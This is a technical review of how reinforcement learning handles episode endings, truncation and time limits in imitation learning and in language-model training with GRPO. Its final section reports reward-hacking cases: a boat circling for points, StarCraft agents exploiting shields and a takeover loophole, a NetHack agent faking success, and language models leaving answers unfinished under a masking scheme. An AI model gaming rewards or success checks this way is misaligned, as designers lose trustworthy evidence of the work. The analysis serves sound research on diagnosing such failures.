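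They tested the formulas with PPO on five small grid tasks, using 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. *Empty* and *DoorKey* end only at the goal. In *GoToDoor*, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts. *RedBlueDoors* ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the learner opened the red one first as required. In *DistShift*, both the goal and a strip of lava end the episode. The table gives success rates:

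| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −log 0.5, no demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log 0.5, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the learner almost never finished an episode before the time limit in any task. A constant negative reward solved *Empty* without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In *GoToDoor*, the learner given the same constant reward went to the nearest door, which was sometimes the red one. DAC's 26 per cent on that task is close to the 25 per cent expected from choosing one of the four doors at random.

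Each rate comes from 60 test runs, 20 for each of three seeds, so the neutral formula's lead over log D in *GoToDoor* is about two runs. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of DAC, which learns only from fresh data, so the table's DAC results are not for the original algorithm.

The argument for neutral rewards assumes that the learner can already find steps that earn R. This soon becomes true in a ten-step grid task, but a walking robot may fall hundreds of times before it finds such steps, and nearly all its rewards are negative until it improves.

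Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, ran GAIL with PPO on six simulated control tasks, with five demonstrations each. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the expert:

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
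| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bipedal walker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The choice of reward formula makes almost no difference for the half-cheetah and Reacher, whose episodes end only at a time limit. In the other four tasks, a fall or a bad posture ends the episode, and −log(1 − D) matches or nearly matches the expert while the neutral formula mostly fails. These tasks mainly reward staying up and moving, so a bias towards survival helps. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagined, but the results don't show how it affects tasks that the robot should finish quickly.

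Performance depends on more than the reward's sign. Wang also tried the exponential of D, which is always positive but ranges only from 1 to about 2.7. It scored 0.56 on the hopper and −0.01 on the ant. Wang guesses that rewarding steps that look nothing like the expert's with at least 1 harms early training. The learning algorithm also mattered. On the bipedal walker, the neutral formula worked very well with TD3 and poorly with PPO.

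### Endings that give away the task

The designers of the hopper task chose to end the episode when the hopper falls. That rule contains information about what they wanted, and a learner with a survival bias can exploit it without the demonstrations, as the learner with the untrained discriminator did. The benchmark score therefore mixes the effects of the demonstrations and the ending rule, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed.

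*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a matched pair designed to expose the effect. Both tasks have three states and last at most ten steps. The learner can alternate between two of the states until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert keeps the episode going in EarlyTerm+ and ends it as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−. An algorithm that learns from the demonstrations should pass both tests, while one that relies on a fixed bias toward long or short episodes will pass only one.

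Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. A paper that reports only "GAIL" on a task with early endings therefore leaves out which implementation it used, and that could decide the result.

A method that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviour clips also failed these tests, for a different reason. The implementation compared clips of equal length without accounting for whether they led to an early end. Since every step has the same reward, all the clips tied, and the method learned nothing from the comparisons. It kept its random initial reward, so some runs performed like the expert while others were no better than chance.

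Researchers can check for this inflation in ordinary benchmarks too. They can repeat the experiment with D fixed at 0.5, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, so that any score the agent still earns can't come from the demonstrations. Or they can keep the simulation running after a fall until a fixed time limit, so that every episode has the same length and a reward offset has no effect.

### Newer methods

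Methods without a discriminator have the same problem. IQ-Learn (2021) trains a Q-function directly on the demonstrations and calculates the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′), with the usual terminal mask on V(s′).

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) shows that IQ-Learn, as used in practice, amounts to TD learning with one fixed reward for the expert's steps and another for the learner's, which are 1 and −1 in the simplest setting. At γ = 0.99, a learner whose steps never resemble the expert's has a value of −100 if it continues forever, but a step that ends the episode has a target of −1, so failing early has a much higher estimated value than continuing.

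LS-IQ gives the terminal state a value of r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is 1 in the expert's data and −1 in the learner's. With γ = 0.99, the target for a fall becomes −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100, so the learner can no longer avoid negative rewards by ending the episode. If the expert and the learner reach the goal equally often, their targets of 100 and −100 average to zero. Falls occur only in the learner's data, so their target stays at −100 and the method can distinguish them from reaching the goal.

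In one test, a point had to reach the centre of an area without touching a zone that ended the episode. The corrected version of IQ-Learn reached the centre consistently, unlike the original. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that the same bias explains why one version of IQ-Learn did badly on the walker and the hopper. They also changed other parts of the algorithm, and attribute a significant share of the improvement to one of those changes, a fixed target for the expert's values.

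They prove that the closed form leads to the same values as bootstrapping, so the choice between them affects only how smoothly the critic learns those values. The evidence on this conflicts. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, applied LS-IQ to a drone that flies between trees using depth images, and found bootstrapping unstable and the closed form better, the reverse of what Kostrikov and colleagues reported. A likely explanation is that r_A is constant in LS-IQ, so the closed form gives a fixed target, whereas in DAC r_a changes whenever the discriminator does.

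The drone's episodes end at the goal or in a collision. Kim and colleagues started with terminal rewards of 2 for the expert and −2 for the learner, and found that the drone received high rewards at terminal states even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. They lowered the 2 to 0. Over 30 simulated flights at each tree density, the drone's average distance before the flight ended was:

| Version | Sparsest forest | Densest forest |
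|---|---|---|
| LS-IQ, bootstrapped, rewards 2 and −2 | 40.4 m | 19.4 m |
| RAPID, closed form, rewards 0 and −2 | 64.1 m | 40.2 m |

The two versions shared the same network and settings, so the treatment of terminal states probably accounts for the gap. The closed form and the lower reward were introduced together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Choosing 0 for success also reintroduces the kind of per-task adjustment that Kostrikov and colleagues wanted to remove. Kim and colleagues also note that many of their expert recordings are fragments that end before a terminal state, a problem they have not solved.

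Accounts of the older methods still commonly assign zero reward after an episode ends. The 2025 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* still gives −log(1 − D) as GAIL's reward.

A related error occurs outside imitation learning. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic to recognise the states that tend to follow an action and uses it to choose actions that lead to a goal. Suppose one action always leads to the goal, while another leads there half the time and otherwise destroys the robot. A destroyed robot visits no further states, so the futures in the data look the same for both actions, and the critic overrates the risky one. The paper proposes adding the logarithm of the share of runs that survive an action to that action's score. For the risky action, this is log 0.5, or about −0.69. Unlike the biases in GAIL, this is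 an estimation error, and correcting it requires only a record of which runs ended in failure. The correction counts a run as a survival if no failure appears before the data stop, and the paper leaves the effect of time limits to future work.

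## How is the end of a response treated when language models are trained?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers who train these models by reinforcement learning set a maximum length, and some answers reach it before they are finished. As with a robot stopped by a time limit, training then requires an assumption about the missing part. However, the usual algorithm for this training has no critic to estimate what the missing part would have been worth.

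### An answer as an episode

The state is the question plus everything the model has generated so far, and each new token is an action. The episode terminates when the model generates the end-of-sequence token, which marks the answer as complete. If the model reaches the length cap first, the software truncates the answer.

In mathematics training, only the last token of a response can have a nonzero reward, which a program assigns by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 for a match and −1 for anything else, while *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and 0.

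Training usually sets the discount factor γ to 1, because a response can run to 10,000 tokens or more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes 10,000 tokens later would be worth about 10⁻⁴⁴ at the start of the response, and even with γ = 0.9999 it would be worth only 0.37. Discounting would also reward a model for giving correct answers sooner and for delaying wrong answers that score −1.

Without discounting, a correct answer yields the same return after 500 tokens as after 15,000. Once a model has found the solution, checking it ten more times doesn't lower the return unless the response reaches the length cap. Similarly, the robot with γ = 1 could stand still before walking to the door without lowering its return.

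The walking robots' state often left out elapsed time, but a language model's state contains the whole text, and so its length. A critic can therefore learn that an unfinished answer loses value as it nears the length cap. Those values go out of date if researchers later raise the cap, as they often do.

### A critic or a group of answers

PPO trains a critic that predicts the final reward from each point in the answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the critic estimates the chance that the answer will be correct. When an answer is cut off at the length limit, PPO can bootstrap from this estimate, as it can when a robot's training episode reaches its time limit.

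*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. Yu and colleagues sample 16 answers per question. If half are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all 16 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

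GRPO never estimates the value of an unfinished answer, so it has no value to bootstrap from when an answer reaches the cap. It could get one only by letting the model keep writing, which would use the computing time that the cap was meant to save. The mathematics experiments described below all use GRPO or a variant of it, so they compare ways of handling cut-off answers without that value.

### Four treatments of a truncated answer

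| Treatment | What a truncated answer receives | Incentive for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | The reward for a wrong answer | Stop early, even with a guess |
| Mask it | No update | Ramble when the answer is likely to be wrong |
| Penalise length gradually | A deduction that grows towards the cap | Stop early, but only once the answer is already long |
| Bootstrap | The critic's estimate at the cap | Neither, if the estimate is accurate |

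One option is to count a response that reaches the length cap as wrong. A model near the cap then scores at least as well by guessing as by leaving the response unfinished, so it learns to finish. But when a sound solution is too long, the algorithm also lowers the probability of every step in it.

The strength of this incentive depends on how the algorithm averages over tokens. The original GRPO averages within each answer first, so a wrong answer of 512 tokens and a truncated one of 20,480 have the same total weight, and each token in the long answer has one-fortieth the weight of a token in the short one. Yu and colleagues found that this averaging failed to discourage gibberish and repetition in very long answers and let their length grow unhealthily. They switched to an average over all tokens in the batch, which gives each token equal weight.

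**Masking.** The program can remove truncated answers from the loss, a practice called *overlong filtering*. This avoids punishing a good solution for its length, but it matters whether the truncated answers still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight has four right answers, two wrong ones and two truncated ones, with rewards of 1 and 0:

| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
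|---|---|---|---|
| Count truncated as wrong | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mask after computing the group's mean | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mask before computing the group's mean | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |

If the program masks unfinished answers before computing the mean, only the six finished answers count, and two-thirds of them are right. For a line of reasoning with a 50 per cent chance of success, finishing has an expected advantage of (0.5 − 0.67)/0.47, or about −0.35, whereas running past the cap has an advantage of zero. Training therefore makes the model less likely to finish whenever its chance of success is below the group's average.

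Masking after computing the mean weakens this effect. The truncated answers lower the mean to 0.5, so finishing has a positive expected advantage whenever the chance of success is above one-half. Finished answers also have an average advantage of +0.33, compared with zero when truncated answers are excluded from the mean, which favours finishing in general.

**A gradual penalty.** Yu and colleagues add a deduction that depends on the answer's length L:

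- 0, if L ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − L) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < L ≤ L_max
- −1, if L > L_max

They set L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, so the deduction starts at 16,384. For an answer of 18,432 tokens it is

(16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5

A correct answer of that length scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong one scores −1.5. An unfinished answer at the cap scores −2, worse than a short wrong answer.

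Within the penalty range, each token lowers the reward by about 0.00024. This creates a small termination bias, as a per-step penalty does for a robot. A model that has written 16,384 tokens can answer now or write another 2,048 tokens and lose 0.5 in reward. Changing a wrong answer to a right one raises the reward by 2, so the extra tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points.

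When training bootstraps from a critic with λ = 1, the advantage of each token in a truncated answer is the critic's estimate at the cap minus its estimate at that token. If the estimated chance of success rose from 0.3 at the start to 0.6 at the cap, the first token gets an advantage of 0.3, so the algorithm reinforces a promising answer even though it never finished.

While the cap stays fixed, no reward corrects the critic's estimate at the cap, just as the robot that always stopped at 50 metres never learned what that position was worth. If the estimate is too high, the model gains by writing text that looks promising and never ends, and if it is too low, the model learns to stop early. Occasionally raising the cap would supply the missing data.

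### Masking at short and long caps

Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, that had not yet learned to reason at length. They tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, and averaged over 32 attempts. Each row adds a change to the ones above it:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with truncated answers penalised | 30 |
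| + masking of truncated answers | 36 |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + only questions with both right and wrong answers | 50 |

Masking added 6 points and the gradual penalty added 3. Each change was tested on top of the earlier ones, so the table doesn't show what the penalty would have achieved without masking. If the mask stayed on, the penalty could affect only finished answers between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens long, because truncated answers no longer contributed to the loss.

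Some of these differences are small enough to be luck. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that sampling alone gives an AIME 2024 average over 32 attempts a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A 6-point gain is much larger than that, but the 1-point gain from equal token weights is smaller. Repeating the training could also change the scores, and the table has only one score for each method.

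Liu, Yang and colleagues compared masking with a negative reward at four caps, using a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it in stages with caps of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens, where K means roughly a thousand. Masking helped clearly at 8K and less at 16K. It made almost no difference at 24K, and at 32K the model did better without it. Only the last comparison comes with a table of scores. It includes LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, in two versions:

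| Treatment in the 32K stage | Length allowed in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Penalised | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Penalised | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The AIME gaps are close to the sampling noise, which is 0.7 points for each AIME 2024 score here. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming problems is more convincing.

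Masking truncated answers helps more at a low length cap than at a high one, largely because more of the answers cut off at a low cap would have been correct if allowed to finish. About 30 per cent of answers exceeded the 8K cap at the start of training. If half of those would have been correct, the algorithm was falsely labelling 15 per cent of all answers as wrong. At a high cap, fewer answers are truncated, and a larger share of those are stuck in repetition and would never have reached a solution. If only 2 per cent are truncated and a tenth of those would have been correct, the false labels fall to 0.2 per cent of all answers. Masking then removes mostly accurate negative examples. Training runs with Qwen3-8B models fit this account, as masking helped substantially at a cap of 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000, where more of the truncated answers were repetitive.

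The purpose of the cap matters too, as it did for robots. When a model is trained and tested with a limit of 32K tokens, the task ends at that limit, so an unfinished answer is a failure. The 8K cap applied only during training, and the model would later be allowed longer answers. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the penalised model also did at least as well when the test allowed 64K. Liu, Yang and colleagues note that this result contradicts DeepCoder, an earlier project that credited masking with better performance at lengths beyond the training cap.

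### The disagreement at 8K

He and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with an 8K cap, and found no lasting benefit from masking. About 40 per cent of answers were truncated at first. They split the expected reward for a question into two factors:

expected reward = chance of finishing × accuracy of finished answers

A model can raise its expected reward by finishing more of its answers or by getting more of the finished ones right. If 60 per cent of answers finish and 70 per cent of those are right, the expected reward is 0.42. If training raises the share that finish to 90 per cent but their accuracy drops to 60 per cent, the reward still rises to 0.54. The reported training run followed this pattern. During the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because truncation fell sharply, even though the accuracy of finished answers also fell sharply. Finished answers began to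 improve slightly only after that.

They then tried both kinds of mask to make the model concentrate on accuracy. Masking before computing the group's mean made finished answers more accurate, but the share of truncated answers rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The group of eight would lead us to expect this, since the model could avoid a negative advantage by not finishing. He and colleagues say this appears to be a form of reward hacking. Masking after computing the mean gave results between those of masking before it and using no mask.

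When He and colleagues tested all three models with a limit of 32K tokens, which is enough for most answers to finish, the models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, but the one trained without a mask used far fewer tokens. They therefore left masking out of their final method. They suggest the first mask may have failed to help partly because it left fewer answers to learn from.

Both teams used an 8K cap and tested with 32K tokens, so neither setting explains why only Liu, Yang and colleagues saw a benefit at this stage. The teams started from different models, and Liu, Yang and colleagues also chose relatively easy questions for the 8K stage and had fewer truncated answers. They do not say whether truncated answers still counted towards the group's mean, a choice that He and colleagues' results show affects how often the model finishes. The size of the disagreement is hard to judge because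 both 8K comparisons appear only as curves.

The larger gain Yu and colleagues report may have similar causes. Their model scored close to zero on AIME before training, whereas the other two teams started from models that already wrote long solutions.

### What a short cap does to hard questions

Researchers sometimes choose a short cap deliberately, to make a model more concise. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could write up to 32,768 tokens and trained it with much lower caps, counting truncated answers as wrong. They tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, including MATH500, which is much easier than AIME:

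| Training cap | Average tokens per answer | Average accuracy | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 55.3% | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 52.3% | 80.9% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The 8,192-token cap cut the length of answers by 71 per cent and average accuracy by only 1.6 points. But accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1 points. A 4,096-token cap lowered it by 9.7 points, a third of the original score. More than 75 per cent of answers to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15 per cent for MATH500.

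GRPO's group comparison makes this worse for hard questions. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are truncated and the other is short and correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the short answer gets an advantage of 3.9 and the others get −0.26 each, even if several were about to succeed. The algorithm strongly reinforces whatever shortcut produced the one correct answer. If all 16 are truncated, the model learns nothing from the question. Masking the truncated answers before computing the mean doesn't help in the first case, because it leaves only one answer and nothing to compare it with.

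The loss can be temporary. When Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a model with an 8K-token cap, its AIME 2025 score fell from 48.4 to 44.6 and its answers shrank from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000. After a further stage at 16K, the model reached 56.7, while a model that skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8. The researchers suggest that the model learned to reason more compactly under the shorter cap, which left it more room for difficult problems later. Training longer at 8K brought no further benefit at 16K.

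He et al. found a similar recovery. Training with an 8K-token cap shortened answers from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens with little change in accuracy, and both length and accuracy rose once they raised the cap. In another comparison, training that started at 8K and moved to 16K reached the same AIME 2024 accuracy as training at 16K throughout, and took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

To keep a model concise, Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose a bonus instead of a tight cap on response length. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and a correct answer below a target length gets an extra 0.5. The cap is far above the target, for example 16,384 tokens for a target of 4,096, so the software rarely truncates a response.

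The bonus limits how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter answer. If a short answer succeeds with probability p and a long one with probability q, their expected scores are 2p − 0.5 and 1.5q − 0.5, so the short answer is better only if p is more than three-quarters of q. Under a hard cap, a long answer counts as wrong, so a short answer with any chance of success is better, however reliable the long one is.

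Liu, Zhou and colleagues also developed versions of the length reward that adjust the target length during training and allow more tokens for harder questions. On AIME 2024, these raised accuracy by 6.1 points over the original model while using 63 per cent fewer tokens. The improvement came from changing the length reward, so it does not show which treatment of truncated answers works best.

More recent work suggests that answer length depends on how varied the model's choices remain, as well as on the cap. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, compared several training methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a cap of 3,072 tokens. Answers first became shorter with every method, but later grew a little longer with methods that preserve *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is.

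The initial drop fits the finding by He and colleagues that finishing is the easiest early gain. The later recovery makes sense if a model must keep trying different lines of reasoning to discover that some longer ones work. But Yang and colleagues were testing ways to preserve entropy and did not vary how truncated answers were treated. They use length as a diagnostic, not as evidence of better reasoning.

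### Agents that take many turns

A language model can also act as an agent that plays a game or edits code over many turns. The end-of-sequence token then ends only the current message, and the task continues after the environment responds. The training program should apply the terminal mask only at the end of the task, because masking at the end of each message trains the critic as if all later turns were worth zero.

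Such an agent can run into limits on the length of one message, the number of turns, or the amount of text the model can take in at once. Each limit can be part of the task or only a way to save computing time.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a collection of over 360 games and puzzles for language models, limits each episode in its 303 standard tasks to 512 turns and keeps the total reward between −1 and 1. The turn limit controls the resources needed to collect each training example. The objective is the sum of the rewards in the episode, so an agent that reaches the limit keeps the reward it has accumulated and gets nothing for later turns. The limit is therefore part of the task, and the value after turn 512 is zero.

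Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared two models before any training on the games. The stronger model did better on 270 of the 303 tasks. It took 23.9 turns per episode on average, compared with 72.8 for the weaker one, and used about 596,000 tokens per episode, compared with 2.15 million. The researchers suggest that the stronger model goes directly to its goal while the weaker one repeats unproductive actions.

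For agents that have a goal to reach, a turn limit is likely to matter most early in training. The reverse is true of walking robots, which fall early when they are unskilled and reach the time limit only once they walk well. Many of the goal-seeking runs that the limit cuts off will be failures, so masking them would remove much of the evidence against repeating useless actions. The averages do not show how many episodes reached 512 turns, so we cannot tell from them how large this effect would be.

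If the turn limit is part of the task, the agent's input also needs to show how many turns remain. A model given the limit and the full history can work this out by counting its past turns. Some agents keep only a short summary of earlier turns to save space, so the program has to include the turn count in each of their prompts.

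## When is ending or prolonging an episode reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means earning a high return under the stated reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. An agent can do this by ending an episode early or by prolonging it, but neither behaviour proves that the agent is hacking the reward. For example, a robot that stands in a corridor and never walks to the door may be collecting more reward than it would get by leaving, which would be reward hacking. But it may instead be earning less than it could because its critic badly undervalues the door, in which case the reward needs no correction.

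### Comparing the returns

Comparing returns, as in the earlier example of the crashing robot, also distinguishes these cases. If the observed behaviour has a higher return than the intended one, the problem is the objective. If it has a lower return, the problem is the value estimates or exploration. Both returns must be calculated with the same discount factor and termination rule as the training program uses.

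Suppose the designer wanted the corridor robot to take nine upright steps and then go through the door, but the robot stands still. The rewards are the usual 1 per upright step and 200 for the door, and the robot can either stand still or go through the door without falling.

| How the designer adds up the rewards | Stand still | Walk to the door | Where the fault appears to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
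| γ = 0.99, no time limit | 100 | 191 | Estimates or exploration |
| γ = 0.999, no time limit | 1,000 | 207 | Objective |
| No discounting, stop after 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 209 | Objective |

A designer would get the last row from a training log that records total scores. If the robot trained with γ = 0.99, the log would lead the designer to suspect the reward, even though the reward already favours the door.

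When the observed behaviour has the lower return, the training data help narrow down the cause. If the data contain many trips through the door and the critic still values the walk at far less than 191, the value calculation probably contains an error, such as a misplaced terminal mask. If the data contain no such trips, the critic was never trained on the 200 and could not have learned it.

The comparison also has to include whatever the program does to the reward. For example, a mask led He and colleagues' language model to leave more answers unfinished, but that mask does not appear in the reward itself.

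### A loop that loses reward

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, made this comparison for PPO agents in a grid world. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, for a reward of up to 1. A second reward imitates appetite. The agent has three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. The needs grow over time, and relieving them earns reward. If D is the sum of the squared needs, the reward for a step is

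D before the step − D after the step

The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, so the total is D at the start minus D at the end. Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75, and the agent can collect at most 0.75 from this reward per episode. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds with discounting.

When the needs grew quickly, some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly. This earned less return than solving the layout, so it was not reward hacking, although it looks like a classic case. Metoyer ran nine of these agents on 200 layouts, and their discounted return averaged −0.94 because the other two needs kept growing. The best of their 1,749 unsolved episodes scored −0.54, while every layout had a solution worth at least 0.97.

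In another experiment, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. The number of training runs that solved the task fell from 71 of 80 to 2, and the agents' choices stayed close to random. Even with this action, an unsolved episode could earn at most 0.75, whereas every layout tested had a solution worth at least 1.46. The objective therefore favoured solving the task, but PPO failed to learn it. Metoyer computed these returns after the experiments, assuming a full view of the grid. The agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch, so their best available policy may have earned less.

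The best solutions used the reset once or twice, sometimes just before the goal. Without discounting, this reward is potential-based shaping with a potential of −D, except that the potential at the end is not zero. A last-moment reset lowers the final D, which slightly increases the total reward.

With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, only 3 of 20 runs solved the task, but with a penalty of 0.1, every run did. Changing the reward can therefore fix a learning failure, so a successful change does not prove that the original reward favoured the bad behaviour.

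### Games in which the end matters

The best-known case of prolonging an episode passes the test for reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress. The trained boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. Its score was on average 20 per cent above that of human players, and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally. OpenAI reports game scores rather than discounted returns, but the gap points clearly to the objective as the cause of the behaviour.

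*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, including a similar one from the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents received reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again when they could have destroyed the units. Destroying an enemy removes a source of reward, much as finishing the race would for the boat.

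Finishing can appear to lower an agent's return even in a task that never ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) model an agent that waits in a common state with no reward until it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can move on to a goal with a large reward before returning to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each step in the common state has a 1 per cent chance of leading to the intermediate state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

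Now suppose people rate the intermediate state highly because it leads to the goal, and the learned reward for it becomes +1. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 1 per step, compared with 0.21 for completing rounds, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The long wait after the goal discourages the agent from finishing, as a terminal state would.

A 2013 program played Nintendo games by searching for sequences of button presses that raised certain numbers in the console's memory. At Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused just before the next one would have lost the game, and left the game paused. The program had no critic, so it compared possible futures directly, and being paused evidently scored better than losing.

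*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes Road Runner agents that die on purpose at a precise moment on Level 1 so that they repeat part of the level. They earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The objective seems at fault if dying is compared with the agent's own poor play on Level 2, but not if it is compared with skilled play. Skilled play presumably earns more, since Saunders and colleagues call the behavior a local optimum in which no human player would get stuck. The trick also relies on play continuing after a death. If losing a life ended the episode, the points from the repeated level would not count.

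They then gave an agent a penalty for dying on Level 1 that exceeded the highest return it could earn by 15,000. Dying there could no longer increase its return, but at random times the agent still got stuck in a policy of dying quickly and taking the penalties. The agents behaved similarly in both experiments, but with the penalty, the behavior came from a failure in learning.

In Pong, the researchers traced such relapses to forgetting. An agent that had learned to avoid a forbidden zone still tried to enter it 0.012 times per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when they switched off further learning, and to zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action. A larger penalty would not prevent relapses caused by forgetting.

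### Flawed rewards and exploitable environments

Dharna and colleagues divide their cases according to what the agent exploits. The circling boat stays within the rules of its game and exploits a reward that poorly represents winning. Other agents have a reasonable reward but exploit a gap in the environment to earn it. Comparing returns does not distinguish the two kinds of case, because the unwanted behaviour earns more in both. A designer can close the gap and compare again. If the intended behaviour now has the higher return, the problem was in the environment.

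In early StarCraft II experiments without rewards for damage, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought well, and the agents' rewards rose. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had penalised the handover instead, the case would have been classed as a flawed reward, so the classification depends partly on which fix is chosen. The researchers could also have treated leaving the area as a termination, so that nothing the built-in player did afterwards would count towards the agents' rewards.

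A faulty test for success can also let an agent finish without doing the task. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It appeared to succeed 40 per cent of the time, but it had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold that made it hallucinate. Monsters then took on random appearances, and the program recorded a success whenever a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

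### Recent agents that stall or rush

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) describes a cart that must balance a pole while driving to region A and then to region B, where it has to stay. A reward machine, which tracks the current stage of the task, sets the rewards. The cart also receives at least 1 per step as an incentive not to drop the pole. Some policies stalled in region A with a total reward of around 800, while completing the task earned about 3,000. This suggests that the problem was in learning rather than in the objective, unless discounting makes stalling worth more than finishing. When the researchers ended episodes in which the cart was stuck, the policies consistently completed the task.

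In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), language models learned to gain administrator rights on Linux test machines, and some versions received a bonus for succeeding in fewer rounds. The bonus made early checkpoints faster. One solved 80 per cent of unseen test cases within five rounds, compared with 67 per cent for a version whose reward took account of cost. But by the end of training, the bonus had lowered success on unseen cases from 83 to 75 per cent with one reward and from 87 to 79 per cent with another.

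The paper suggests that the models may have optimised the round count in a way that made them worse at the task. Success on unseen cases also fell without the bonus, while training success stayed high, so overfitting explains part of the drop. With 100 test runs per checkpoint, either 8-point drop could be due to chance, although success fell in both cases.

The failures of Metoyer's agents, the stalled cart and the hurried language models all date from 2026, and none of them depends on a wrong value after termination.

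### Repairs and what they may break

| Cause | Repair | What the repair may break |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can collect a bonus repeatedly | Pay it once, or reward changes in a potential | Nothing may be left to reward finishing |
| Ending gives up more reward than it pays | Raise the reward for finishing | The agent accepts more risk to finish |
| Ending avoids further costs | Raise the failure penalty or remove the step cost | The agent may become too cautious or too slow |
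| A brief visit to the goal is enough | Require the agent to stay there | Success becomes rarer early in training |
| The environment has a loophole | Close it | The change may also block legitimate solutions |
| The value estimates are wrong | Correct the mask or the bootstrapping | A flaw in the reward may start to show |
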